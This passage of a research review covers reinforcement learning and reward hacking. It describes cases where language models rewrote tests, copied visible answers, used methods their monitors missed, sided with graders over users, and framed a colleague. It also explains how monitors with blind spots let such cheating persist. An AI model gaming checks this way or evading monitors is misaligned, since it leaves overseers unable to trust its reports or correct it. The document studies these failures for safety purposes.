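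So the claim about content holds in a weaker form. Changing the content while keeping the method made a very large difference at both companies, and developers with poor results from demonstrations should probably improve the responses before they switch to RL. Finding out whether content matters more than method would require changing both in the same experiment, and the answer would also depend on the behavior. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, trained models on one value at a time, by SFT or DPO, and measured how 66 values changed. The similarity of two values' written descriptions hardly predicted whether training on one would affect the other, with a correlation of 0.05. Comparing the models' internal activity predicted this better, with a correlation of up to 0.45. A developer therefore can't assume that training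 on honesty will extend to spending limits because the two sound related.

Kutasov and colleagues do not believe that their methods would reduce the risk of a model learning to reward hack in RL environments that encourage it. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained a Llama model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as an acceptable way to find flaws, hoping to limit the damage from later learning to cheat. The model adopted this view in conversation and defended it when challenged, but after RL on coding tasks that rewarded cheating, it behaved worse in other situations than a model that had never seen the documents. The documents excused cheating rather than arguing against it, so the experiment does not show that Anthropic's training would fail in the same way. It does show that a model's stated views before RL can be a poor guide to its behavior after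 RL that rewards violations.

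## Penalties that catch only some violations

Shen's penalty covered every violation in training because the software that ran the tasks also recorded each breach. Few developers will have such a complete check. Most rely on monitors, which may be simple programs, classifiers that read a model's internal activity, or other language models. Any of these can miss violations. In the three-option example, a penalty that missed one shortcut made that shortcut the model's usual choice. In experiments on real models, the same thing happens under some conditions but not others.

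### A monitor with a blind spot

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, built six small environments with this flaw. In one, a tiny model with 135 million parameters answers questions such as what color a banana is. A correct answer earns 1 point. On color questions, the words "indeed", "actually", "exactly" and "quite" each earn another 0.1 points, a bonus that stands in for a loophole in the scoring. A monitor flags three of the words but not "indeed".

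The model often used both "indeed" and "actually" without a penalty, but consistently wrote "indeed" when flagged answers were penalized. The other five environments gave the same result. The penalty nearly ended the forms of cheating that the monitor could detect, but the model still cheated at a high rate in ways the monitor couldn't detect. Discarding the flagged attempts worked no better.

The researchers adjusted the loopholes and the monitors until models trained with ordinary RL learned the detectable form of cheating and a penalty failed to suppress the undetectable one. The six environments therefore show that this can happen, but the researchers did not measure how often it happens in practice. Before any training, the model in the banana example already used one of the rewarded words in 8.0% of its answers, and in 6.4% the monitor would not have detected it. A penalty shifts probability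 toward what a model already does, which here included the undetected form.

A larger experiment used Qwen3-8B and an arithmetic game. The model submitted a solution together with the test that checked it, and earned full reward if the solution passed. It could cheat by tampering with the test or the problem, and the monitor detected only one of the three main methods. After a short round of SFT and before RL, the model cheated in 4.7% of attempts. After RL with a penalty, it never used the method the monitor could detect, so the monitor reported no cheating, but it used one of the other methods in about 26% of attempts. The size of the penalty made no real difference.

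### What the model carried to other tasks

Ward and colleagues then tested the same models, without further training, on LeetCode programming problems with a similar loophole. The table shows how often each model cheated, by method.

| Method | Before RL | RL without penalty | RL with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A test that always passes (penalized in training) | 0.0% | 19.2% | 0.4% |
| Replaced test cases | 1.7% | 7.1% | 9.6% |
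| Copying answers from the visible test (impossible in training) | 8.8% | 31.2% | 28.8% |

The penalty generalized to an unfamiliar kind of task, where the model still avoided the penalized method. But it did not extend to copying answers, which became more than three times as common even though training had neither rewarded nor penalized it. The most likely reason is that undetected cheating in the arithmetic game still earned full reward, and the model generalized from that to other ways of cheating.

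These are averages over three training runs, and the 28.8% has a standard error of about 10 points, so the pattern needs to be replicated. It was also weaker on HumanEval, an easier set of programming problems. Cheating of all kinds totaled about 7% there with the penalty, compared with 1.4% before RL and 29% after RL without a penalty.

### Deleting the part that learned to cheat

Ward and colleagues propose GRAFT, a remedy that leaves the reward unchanged. They add two sets of new neurons to the model and freeze the rest. Attempts that the monitor flags change only one of the sets, while all other attempts change both. After training, they delete the set that learned from the flagged attempts. The kind of cheating that the monitor recognizes still earns reward throughout training, so the model has little to gain by finding another kind, and deleting the neurons removes most of the habit.

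In the arithmetic game, the model cheated in up to 38% of attempts before the deletion and 1.6% after it, which is below the starting model's rate. It also solved roughly 16 percentage points more problems than the starting model on a version without the loophole. When the researchers let every attempt change both sets of neurons, the model still cheated in about 22% of attempts after one set was deleted, so the lower rate depended on separating the flagged attempts.

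Models trained with GRAFT often learned the intended task less well than models trained with a penalty. In one of the small environments, swapping which words the monitor could detect left the final model cheating about 60% of the time. If a model comes to cheat on every attempt during training, it has no honest attempts left to learn from. Training in the small environments also penalized flagged answers in a fifth of the attempts, so those results can't be attributed to GRAFT alone.

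The researchers also tested a version of GRAFT for SFT, training Qwen3-32B on recorded runs of coding agents. Half of the runs cheated, and a fifth of the cheating runs were labeled. When instructed to cheat, the GRAFT model never did, while the untrained model and a model trained by SFT on only honest runs each cheated on about 30% of tasks. The researchers trained only one model per method, and without the instruction most of the models cheated on fewer than about 5% of tasks.

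### How large a penalty must be when the monitor misses some cheating

Shen's condition for a sufficient penalty assumed complete detection, but it is easy to extend. Suppose honest work passes the tests with probability $q$ and earns $R$ when it passes, while cheating always passes. If the monitor catches a share $d$ of the cheating attempts and takes $\lambda$ from each, cheating earns $R - d\lambda$ on average and honest work earns $qR$. Training makes cheating less common only if

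$$\lambda > \frac{(1-q)R}{d}$$

With $R = 1$ and honest work passing a fifth of the time, the penalty must exceed 0.8 if the monitor catches all cheating, 1.6 if it catches half, and 8 if it catches a tenth. No penalty is large enough for a kind of cheating that the monitor never catches, which explains why changing the penalty's size didn't help in the arithmetic game. Under this formula, harder tasks also need larger penalties, because honest work earns less reward on average when it fails more often.

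Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025) describe a run that went wrong in this way in *Steering RL Training*. They trained Qwen3-4B on LeetCode problems, where it could cheat by writing its own version of the function that tests its code. Well-formatted answers earned 0.5, and passing the tests earned another 3. The monitor was right 90% of the time, and each answer it flagged lost 3. Cheating therefore earned an average of 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8, while an honest failure earned 0.5. By the formula, the penalty had to exceed 3.33 on problems that the model never solved honestly. The formula leaves out false alarms, which raise that threshold. Wong and colleagues suggest 4, but warn that a larger penalty also does more harm when the monitor flags honest work.

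Average reward doesn't fully determine whether a model learns to cheat, though. With a monitor that was right only 70% of the time, cheating earned an even higher average reward (1.4 by the same calculation), yet the final cheating rate didn't pass 20% in any of those penalty runs. The starting model had tried this loophole in just 0.09% of attempts. A behavior that rare may disappear after a few unlucky penalties, before the model has learned that it raises the average reward.

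### When a caught cheat still beats an honest failure

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, varied the size of the penalty more systematically. Their monitor reads the internal activity of a Qwen3-8B coding agent as it writes and scores how much the work looks like cheating, from 0 to 1. In RL, the agent earned 1 for passing the visible tests, minus the score times a weight. With a weight of 1, a cheating attempt that passes the tests and that the monitor scores at 0.9 still earns 0.1. An honest attempt that fails earns nothing, so GRPO reinforces the cheating attempt over the honest one even though the monitor flagged it.

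In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) compared two penalties for taking shortcuts in coding tasks. They used pairs of everyday sentences unrelated to code to extract a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to taking shortcuts. Attempts that scored above their group's average in this direction lost reward. One penalty subtracted an amount proportional to the score, and the other shrank the reward by a fraction that grew with the score. Before the penalty, cheating earned 3.5, and honest code that ran but failed the tests earned 0.5.

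The table shows the reward for a detected cheat in each study. These rewards are for a monitor score of 0.9 with Qwen and a shortcut score one standard deviation above the group's average with Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. The last column gives cheating as a share of passing solutions for Qwen and of all test attempts for Phi-4-mini.

| Model and penalty | Detected cheat earns | Honest failure earns | Cheating after training |
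|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, weight 0.5 | 0.55 | 0 | 81.3% |
| Qwen, weight 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 29.8% |
| Qwen, weight 10 | −8.00 | 0 | 2.7% |
| Phi, subtracted, strength 2 | 1.50 | 0.5 | 64.8% |
| Phi, shrunk, strength 1 | 0.94 | 0.5 | 84.0% |
| Phi, shrunk, strength 2 | −1.62 | 0.5 | 24.9% |

Without a penalty, the rates were 81.6% for Qwen and 99.9% for Phi. In both studies, cheating stayed common as long as a detected cheat was worth more than an honest failure, and fell sharply once it was worth less. Wu and Tang say their better version worked because it concentrated the penalty on high-reward attempts. The arithmetic suggests, more simply, that only that version made the penalty big enough at a strength of 2.

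Even with the best setting, Phi cheated on a quarter of attempts. This may be partly because the penalty depends on comparisons within a group. If every attempt in a group involves cheating, about half score below average and receive no penalty.

A penalty weight near the threshold can work with longer training. When Jiang and colleagues extended training at a weight of 1, cheating fell to 0.0% of passing solutions with their monitor. It stayed at 50.9% with a competing monitor, which reads the model's internal state after the model is asked whether it answered truthfully. When the penalty is barely large enough, small differences in a monitor's confidence can determine whether the model stops cheating.

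At a penalty weight of 10, honest passing solutions rose from 8.2% of attempts to 27.4%, so strong penalties did not make the agent passive. But the prompt in this experiment told the agent to make the tests pass by any means necessary. The penalty therefore trained it to ignore an instruction, whereas Shen's penalty enforced a limit stated in the instructions. A prompt that merely said the tests were read-only produced no cheating in 160 attempts, which makes the low cheating rates after training harder to interpret.

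### Cheating that comes back

The other term in the formula is $q$, the chance that honest work succeeds. Wu and Tang studied what happens when it is low. They allowed Phi and a three-billion-parameter Llama model to rewrite the tests but never suggested it. Both models tried rewriting the tests from the start, but their own code failed the new tests. After about ten training steps, they mostly stopped doing this and attempted the problems honestly. Most of the problems were too hard for them, and after about 25 steps they went back to rewriting the tests, this time successfully. The same sequence occurred in all five runs of each model.

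With easier problems, Phi kept working honestly, but Llama, which solved fewer of them, went back to cheating. The researchers also capped how many correct solutions could count in each training step, and the lower the cap, the sooner cheating returned. A falling violation rate early in RL therefore doesn't prove that a model has learned to respect a limit, since the model may only have failed to find a violation that works. The results also give developers a reason to choose training tasks that the model can often complete within the rules, regardless of the penalty.

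### Penalizing attempts or throwing them out

When a monitor flags an attempt, a developer can subtract points as a penalty or screen the attempt out, removing it from the group before the model learns from the rest. Wong and colleagues compared the two methods. With no intervention, the final model cheated on 79% of problems. With a perfect monitor, penalties reduced this to about zero and screening to 0.9%. The gap between penalties and screening was wider with weaker monitors. Across all the monitors they tried, cheating ended above 20% in four screening runs but only one penalty run.

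Cheating rose slowly to 0.9% even with screening by a perfect monitor, because the monitor counted an attempt as cheating only if the code failed the real tests. Answers that solved the problem but also replaced the test function stayed in the training data, and the model learned to replace it more often. Unlike screening, a penalty directly makes cheating less likely and can also reduce closely related behavior.

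As in Yu's experiment with recorded runs, a violation taught the model more as a negative example than it did by being absent.

Monitor errors do more harm when training uses penalties than when it uses screening. At equal monitor accuracy, models trained with screening solved about 2.3 percentage points more of the problems than models trained with penalties. GRPO applies a penalty to a whole response, so a false alarm discourages everything in it, including good code.

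When choosing a monitor to base penalties on, the share of violations it catches matters more than its overall accuracy. A classifier that read the model's internal activity was right only 80% of the time during training, yet penalties based on it ended cheating in all three runs. With a simulated monitor that was 90% accurate, cheating averaged 15% because of one bad run. A language model acting as judge was right only about half the time but caught 85% to 95% of the cheating. Penalties based on it still protected against cheating, although the model being trained learned less about coding.

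Wu and Tang's comparison also shows that a signal's effect depends heavily on how it is used. When they used their shortcut direction to suppress the matching activity while Phi was generating its attempts, Phi still cheated 72.3% of the time. With a penalty from an outside judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, it cheated 31.6% of the time. The shortcut direction worked better than the judge when it was used to shrink rewards, but much worse when it was used to subtract a penalty. In the best condition, Phi also recovered most of its coding ability, solving 12.0% of the LeetCode test problems, compared with 1.2% after unrestrained cheating and 15.2% after training with no loophole.

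A penalty's reach also depends on what the monitor counts as a violation. Jiang and colleagues trained two versions of several monitors, one to recognize any attempt to cheat and the other to recognize only cheating that worked. On tasks with editable tests, most monitors of the second type rated failed attempts as less suspicious than honest work. Wu and Tang's models began with failed attempts and later found a version that worked. A penalty based on a monitor of the second type would not have penalized those early attempts.

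Finally, including a monitor in the reward can make it worse, because training favors whatever it misses. When Jiang and colleagues used a simple text-based detector for the penalty, cheating rose again to 46% of passing solutions in training, and the detector ended up ranking cheats as less suspicious than honest solutions. Their own monitor, which was not used in that training, still flagged 96% of the cheats. Keeping one good detector out of the reward is a simple way to check whether a low violation rate is real. Wong and colleagues found that monitor accuracy fell by about 16 points in the runs where cheating took hold and changed little in the others, although they had too few runs to be sure why.

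### Avoiding violations, or avoiding the grader's disapproval

A model that stops breaking a rule may have learned to respect the rule, or only to avoid whatever its grader (the procedure that scores it) penalizes. The two look the same in training as long as the grader catches every violation, but the difference shows when the grader is absent or misses some violations.

Reinforcement alone is enough to produce a habit that a penalty misses. The small model that learned to write "indeed" surely did so without thinking about its grader. A more capable model could also work out what the grader rewards and act on that, which would be a more general strategy and harder to notice. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking and defines it as the degree to which a model's behavior depends on its beliefs about what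 the grader rewards.

Researchers tested whether a model follows its developers' preferences or its grader's by changing its beliefs about both. They trained one copy of the model on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. They trained a second copy on documents that reversed the two preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. The first copy should keep the promise more often than the second if the model follows its developers' preferences, and less often if it follows the grader's.

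The models came from an RL run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. On 14 coding evaluations, the models also increasingly sided with the grader over users or developers on trivial matters such as quotation mark style. Their preferences changed comparatively little when the documents set two other parties against each other, so RL had not just made them more responsive to documents in general. Training another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, to reward hack raised its average shift toward the grader from 33 to 86 points.

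Low violation rates can be misleading. A developer who saw only the 9% would think the late model very honest, and more honest than the early one. Højmark and colleagues argue that a penalty may likewise teach a reward-seeking model a fact about its grader without changing its aims. They cite earlier work in which safety training generalized less well when a model was more aware of its graders.

The experiment does not test that argument directly. It did not include penalizing dishonesty and then testing the model in unfamiliar cases, and it had no version trained on demonstrations instead of rewards. On the early model, both sets of documents lowered promise-breaking well below its original rate, probably by making honesty more salient, so the exact percentages depend on the method and are a weaker result than the growth of the gap during RL.

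An experiment at Anthropic suggests that behavior learned this way can be closely tied to grading. According to the essay *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Claude on badly flawed tasks. The model then cheated on other graded tasks but behaved normally elsewhere, unless the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader easy to see.

### Why varied training could cut both ways

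Varied training helped in several earlier experiments, including the one by Jagadeesh and colleagues, probably because a narrow habit doesn't work across many different settings. But a model can succeed across those settings by attending to the grader.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows an equation from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, to describe which traits spread during RL. Its core is the covariance between having a trait and earning reward. For a trait that an attempt either has or lacks, this equals

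$$p(1-p)\,(\bar r_{\text{with}} - \bar r_{\text{without}})$$

where $p$ is the share of attempts with the trait and the two $\bar r$ terms are the average rewards with and without it. Take cheating as the trait, and the condition for it to decline is the same as the condition on $\lambda$ above. But the trait can also be something that the reward never mentions, such as reasoning about the grader. If that reasoning appears in 10% of attempts, which earn 0.6 on average while the rest earn 0.4, the covariance is 0.018 and the trait spreads.

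*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, 2026) develops a framework of this kind, called Trait Selection Decomposition, and checks it on several RL setups. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computation, favors strategies that earn reward across environments, including reward-seeking. For example, if a developer divides a fixed amount of training evenly among a hundred environments, a trick that works in only one gets a hundredth of the practice, while a habit of working out what the grader rewards gets practice in all of them. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to the same hypothesis. In that model, enough variety made reward-seeking dominant even when it was very rare at first.

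If the penalties caught every violation, respecting stated limits would also be rewarded in all hundred environments. According to the theory, variety favors general strategies over narrow ones, but whether the model learns to respect limits or to seek reward depends on the training environments where those two strategies behave differently. When a violation escapes the monitor, reward-seeking gets more reward than restraint. A few such environments in a large and varied mixture could matter more than their number suggests, though nobody has yet measured how many it takes to make a model favor reward-seeking.

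### What differed where penalties carried over

Some penalties clearly taught more than the cases they covered. When every violation was detected during training, Shen's model followed changing rules even in workflows it had never practiced. Wong and colleagues cite research at Anthropic in which penalties based on a perfect monitor also kept learned reward hacking from leading to wider misconduct. The models could still have been seeking reward, because a model that expected the same grader to enforce the new rules would have behaved the same way.

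The most obvious difference from the experiments where penalties failed is the share of cheating that gets detected, though which cheats the monitor misses seems to matter as much as how many. If it misses one in ten at random, every way of cheating still risks a penalty, so a larger penalty can make up for the misses. But if it never detects one particular method, the model can use that method without being penalized, and increasing the penalty doesn't help.

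The studies also differed in how varied their training was. Ward and colleagues penalized one kind of cheating in one arithmetic game, which gave the model little reason to learn anything broader. But variety can't be the whole explanation, because Wong and colleagues also used a single loophole in a single kind of task, and their penalties mostly worked.

Whether the unpenalized violation still paid looks to me like the wrong thing to leave out of any explanation.

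## How far cheating spreads when it is learned from examples or from reward

In Ward and colleagues' arithmetic game, cheating that escaped the penalty carried over to programming problems. Learned cheating therefore offers another way to compare RL with SFT. If whatever a model learns through RL generalizes further than what it learns through SFT, the same should be true of bad habits.

### An arithmetic game with an editable test

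Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied a similar game in *Countdown-Code*. The model gets a few numbers and a target, and must write an expression that uses each number once and equals the target. It receives one file with the numbers, the target and a blank for the expression, and another with the test. It returns both files, so it can change either.

In one puzzle, the numbers are 6, 10, 83 and 96 and the target is 57. Two of the trained models missed the solution, 83 − 96 ÷ 6 − 10. One rewrote the test so that it always passed. The other wrote 96 + 83 + 6 − 10, which equals 175, and changed the target to 175.

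Khalifa and colleagues score each attempt twice. The proxy reward is 1 if the returned test passes, and RL trains on this score plus a basic reward for correct formatting. The true reward is 1 if the expression solves the original puzzle, and the researchers use it only for measurement. An attempt counts as cheating if its proxy reward is 1 and its true reward is 0. An attempt that solves the puzzle and also rewrites the test therefore does not count as cheating. Wong and colleagues' perfect monitor had the same gap, which let a bad habit grow.

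The standard prompt doesn't include a rule that the test is off limits, so the game measures whether a model picks up a shortcut and is weaker evidence of whether it would break a stated rule.

### A few bad examples before RL

Khalifa and colleagues trained eight open models with three to eight billion parameters. When they applied RL directly, only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to cheat, while the others got better at the game.

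Next, the researchers added SFT before RL, using solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, which sometimes cheated when it could not find an answer. They kept the 15,599 solutions that passed the test, as developers commonly do, and about 1.2% of these were cheats. After SFT, the models still almost never cheated. During RL, the cheating rate rose above 80% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, neither of which had learned to cheat from RL alone.

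A small change in a rare behavior can matter this much because RL only reinforces behavior that occurs in the sampled attempts. Each training step covered 32 puzzles with eight attempts at each, for 256 in total. A model that cheats once in 100,000 attempts would cheat roughly once every 390 steps, and the run lasted only several hundred. A model that cheats 1% of the time, which an ordinary test could easily overlook, would cheat two or three times per step, and each cheat would earn full reward on a puzzle where honest attempts may be failing.

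The same examples did not affect every model. Llama-3.1-8B kept cheating near zero throughout RL, while Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. But in another experiment with only 2,000 examples, 100 of them (5%) cheats, Llama-3.2-3B ended up cheating about 80% of the time. The 190 cheats in the earlier set had affected the same model much less, so the share of cheats seems to matter more than their number. A smaller set also gives a model less practice at solving puzzles honestly, which may make it more likely to cheat during RL.

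SFT also seems to have affected the method of cheating. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated after training on o4-mini's examples, it nearly always rewrote the test, whereas Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, trained by RL alone, always changed the target. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the examples taught a particular exploit. That is plausible, since o4-mini also tampered with the test, but the two models differ in size as well as training.

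### From puzzles to programming

The researchers then tested three models on HumanEval, showing each model up to three test cases per problem and hiding the rest. Another language model judged whether a solution cheated, for instance by returning the visible answers without computing anything. The cheating rate is the share of cheats among solutions that pass the visible tests.

This rate rose from 0.03 before any training to 0.38 after SFT and RL for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and from 0.04 to 0.41 for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. For Qwen3-8B, it was 0.03 after SFT and 0.17 after RL, so nearly all of the spread in that model occurred during the RL stage. On harder LeetCode problems, the three models' final rates were between 0.10 and 0.14.

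This way of counting can exaggerate the rise, because a model that gets worse at honest coding has fewer honest passes in the total, but that can't explain most of the rise. For the rate to go from 0.03 to 0.38 without any additional cheating, honest passes would have to fall by 95%. Human annotators agreed with the judge on between 75% and 96% of HumanEval cases, which is good enough for differences this large.

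Khalifa and colleagues argue that the models learned a general disposition to exploit tests, since the models rewrote the test in the game but copied answers on HumanEval. This evidence is a bit weaker than it looks. The judge was most likely to report copied and hardcoded answers because its instructions described them. The HumanEval prompt also had the same two files as the game and nearly the same wording.

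The experiment also doesn't show that RL spreads cheating further than SFT for the same amount of practice at cheating. Only 1.2% of the SFT examples were cheats, whereas late in RL most of the rewarded attempts were. A fairer comparison would fine-tune a fresh copy of the model on the cheats recorded during RL.

Cheating learned through RL can also persist when the instructions change. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model trained to code under one system prompt cheated in 53.6% of cases under another that explicitly prohibited cheating. The researchers suppressed this by keeping the model's responses under its default prompt close to those of the original model. To their surprise, this also suppressed cheating under the training prompt. They suspect the restriction made the model less likely to try cheating, so RL had little cheating to reinforce, whereas SFT would have kept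 supplying examples of it.

### Cleaning the examples or penalizing the cheats

Khalifa and colleagues tried several remedies on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The simplest was to remove every cheat from the SFT data and repeat the same RL. Cheating stayed near zero throughout, and by the end the model solved about 78% of the puzzles, more than under any other remedy.

Another remedy kept the bad examples but added a reward penalty $p$ during RL:

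$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the test passes and the puzzle is solved} \\ 1-p & \text{if the test passes but the puzzle is not solved} \\ 0 & \text{if the test fails} \end{cases}$$

Penalties of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75 all brought cheating in the game below 20%, and larger penalties worked better. This may seem odd, because even at 0.75 a caught cheat still earns 0.25, while an honest failure earns nothing. In the coding experiments by Jiang and colleagues and by Wu and Tang, cheating stayed common when a caught cheat earned more than an honest failure.

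The difference probably comes from how often honest attempts succeed. If every cheat is caught and the full reward is 1, the earlier condition for cheating to become less common reduces to $p > 1-q$, where $q$ is the chance that an honest attempt succeeds. If the model can solve 78% of the puzzles, a penalty above 0.22 is enough on average. The models in those coding experiments solved far fewer problems honestly, so they needed larger penalties. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) is consistent with this explanation. In its experiments, RL made agents worse on outside tests, apparently because they learned to stop early, but made them better when they started from more varied SFT. The researchers attribute the improvement to abilities the agents gained from the varied demonstrations, which left them less reason to use shortcuts.

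The penalties also kept much of the cheating from spreading to programming. As the penalty grew, the HumanEval cheating rate dropped from 0.38 to 0.15, and the LeetCode rate, which had been 0.14, dropped to 0.03. But the penalties did not make the model more honest at programming than it had been at the start, and 0.15 is still five times the original model's rate on HumanEval.

Khalifa and colleagues did not report the filtered model's results on either programming benchmark, so the two remedies can be compared only inside the game, where filtering did better, and not on how far cheating spreads. The filtered model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had never learned to cheat when trained with RL alone, so removing the bad examples may just have restored that result. Filtering would probably do much less for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which found the exploit on its own.

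Filtering requires reliably checking each example once, before training, while a penalty requires running a detector on every new attempt. In this game, the detector only has to compare the returned files with the originals.

Telling the model in the prompt not to change the test suppressed cheating faster than the penalties did, but the model then solved only about 40% of the puzzles with the milder wording and none with the stricter wording. A developer who compared the remedies only by cheating rate would have missed this loss and chosen the worst one.

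### The same lesson in different models

Cheating taught entirely by SFT can spread well beyond the tasks used to teach it. *School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor and colleagues, 2025) trained models on examples of cheating at everyday tasks whose prompts reveal a flawed grading method. In one task, the model writes a thank-you note and the grader counts phrases such as "grateful". Thaman (2026) reports in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* that the trained models also cheated in new settings and, in some cases, behaved harmfully in ways unrelated to cheating.

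How far cheating spreads depends heavily on the model. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. For *Investigating reward hacking*, it fine-tuned models on 371 examples covering 13 of these kinds and tested them on the other 13. When the prompt asked the models to look for exploits, GPT-OSS 20B, an open OpenAI model, and Qwen3 32B each succeeded in about 35% of cases. Without that request, GPT-OSS still cheated in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%.

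Both models had learned how to cheat about equally well, but only one had learned to do it without being asked. Their training method and examples were the same, so the difference must come from the models. The researchers had also tried RL on smaller Qwen3 models, which learned to cheat very slowly unless told to look for exploits.

Qwen models are not resistant to cheating in general. In Countdown-Code, Qwen3-8B cheated more than most of the other models, and the only model that resisted was a Llama model. A likely reason is that a single trick works on every puzzle in Countdown-Code, while each of EleutherAI's problems requires finding the right exploit among many. A model that rarely succeeds when it tries to cheat gets little reinforcement for trying.

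Thaman's own results are better evidence about two particular models than about training methods, though they seem to favor the view that RL is to blame for cheating. On a set of office-like computing tasks, DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mainly on SFT, took a forbidden shortcut in 0.6% of runs. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which received RL directly after its initial training, did so in 13.9%. The two models share an architecture and initial training, but everything after that differs, including whether the model ever learned to act as an assistant. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had no violations on the same tasks, although Anthropic also uses RL.

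### When cheating changes a model's character

A more worrying kind of spread is emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model malicious in unrelated conversations. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, tested this at OpenAI with both supervised fine-tuning and RL. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 bad answers, such as insecure code or wrong advice about health or car repair. They also trained o3-mini by RL with graders that rewarded bad answers in four of the same areas. In separate experiments, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on solutions that cheated on coding tests, and an o3-mini model trained by RL learned to cheat because its grader missed changes to the tests.

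| What training taught | SFT on GPT-4o | RL on o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Bad advice or insecure code | Broad misalignment | Broad misalignment |
| Cheating on coding tests | 0% on the main misalignment test, but more deception and sabotage of oversight | 0% on the main misalignment test, but more deception and sabotage of oversight |

The results vary with what the model learned to do (the rows) and hardly at all with whether it learned from examples or from reward (the columns). The columns don't match exactly, since only the fine-tuned model invented more facts about events it could not know. They also use different models. Even so, this is some of the best evidence that how broadly training generalizes depends on what the model learns.

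In the RL experiments, versions of o3-mini without safety training became more misaligned than the ordinary version, whereas with SFT, earlier safety training made no real difference. Wang and colleagues suggest that the starting model's behavior matters more in RL because the model trains on its own responses. If so, RL might spread cheating widely in a model already inclined to cheat, but only narrowly in one that isn't.

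"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" offers an explanation for why narrow training has such broad effects. The researchers used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into recognizable features, and found one that is most active on the speech of morally questionable characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Training on bad advice seems to make a model more likely to act like such a character, including in ways unrelated to the advice.

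The feature became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, but the tests did not detect misalignment until the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. As in Countdown-Code, a small share of bad examples may change a model before ordinary tests detect the change.

### Cheating that stayed cheating

In 2026, researchers ran a larger test of RL on Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b. They trained both models on varied coding tasks with many different loopholes, without telling them the loopholes existed. Some exploits were inventive. For example, GPT-OSS replaced the program that runs shell commands with one that always reports success.

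Both models then cheated more often in environments they had not trained in, including a chess task and the tasks from *School of Reward Hacks*. But the cheating spread unevenly. The models often tried the first trick that came to mind and then gave up. In a maze task, the few attempts that found and exploited the file that calculated the reward succeeded, but in most attempts the models never looked for it. The models seem to have learned a collection of tricks more than a determination to earn reward by any means.

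The models' character also barely changed. On six tests of serious misconduct, such as sabotage or helping malicious users, scores stayed around zero, except that Kimi sometimes failed one test it had also failed before training. When the researchers told the models in very strong terms that cheating was unacceptable, while still rewarding it, the models kept cheating but did not become malicious.

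SFT on insecure code, by contrast, made both models broadly misaligned. That comparison changes the content as well as the method, so the difference may not be due to the method. Insecure code harms the person who asked for it, while passing a test by a trick need not harm anyone. When Wang and colleagues used SFT to teach cheating, the main misalignment score also stayed at zero.

Other RL experiments had worse outcomes. Anthropic reported broad misalignment after models cheated in its own training environments, and Jose and Stastny produced it in an open model, Llama-3.3-70B, by training on only 103 coding problems. When they closed the loopholes and repeated the training, misalignment did not rise, so the cheating had caused the increase, not RL itself.

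They also prevented the spread by changing the training prompt to say that cheating was acceptable in this case. The model still learned to cheat, but its misalignment score stayed close to that of models that hadn't. Khalifa and colleagues used a related prompt that pointed out the loophole. Their models cheated almost every time with the prompt but almost never once it was removed. Such prompts greatly changed how broadly the training generalized, even though the reward was the same.

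Using a prompt that excuses bad responses during training may not fully protect against misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), GPT-4.1 trained on bad responses under such a prompt sometimes gave misaligned answers when that exact prompt was used again. The rate was 21.6% when another model had written the training responses and 11.6% when GPT-4.1 had written them itself, so on-policy data reduced the hidden effect but did not remove it.

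In *Some natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) tried to reproduce Anthropic's result with four open models. When the prompt described the exploits, the models learned to cheat in most RL runs, even though the prompt also included a request not to use them. Misalignment was much less consistent. The most misaligned model from these runs had an average misalignment rate of 6.4% across six tests, mostly because it framed a colleague for misconduct in 27% of cases. In other runs, the researchers taught the models about the exploits through documents, and one of those models framed the colleague 65% of the time.

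These four RL experiments don't agree, so the use of RL alone cannot determine how far cheating spreads. The experiments differ in their models, their prompts, and whether a few exploits worked everywhere. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time. One problem with the obvious hypothesis that varied loopholes protect a model's character is that Anthropic's environments were probably varied too.

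### Training past the point of learning

Length of training may also help explain the disagreement. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned twelve open models on insecure code, twice each, and compared them with copies trained on secure code. Only the two largest instruction-trained models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became broadly misaligned both times, and three others did so once. Misalignment generally increased with model size (correlation 0.67).

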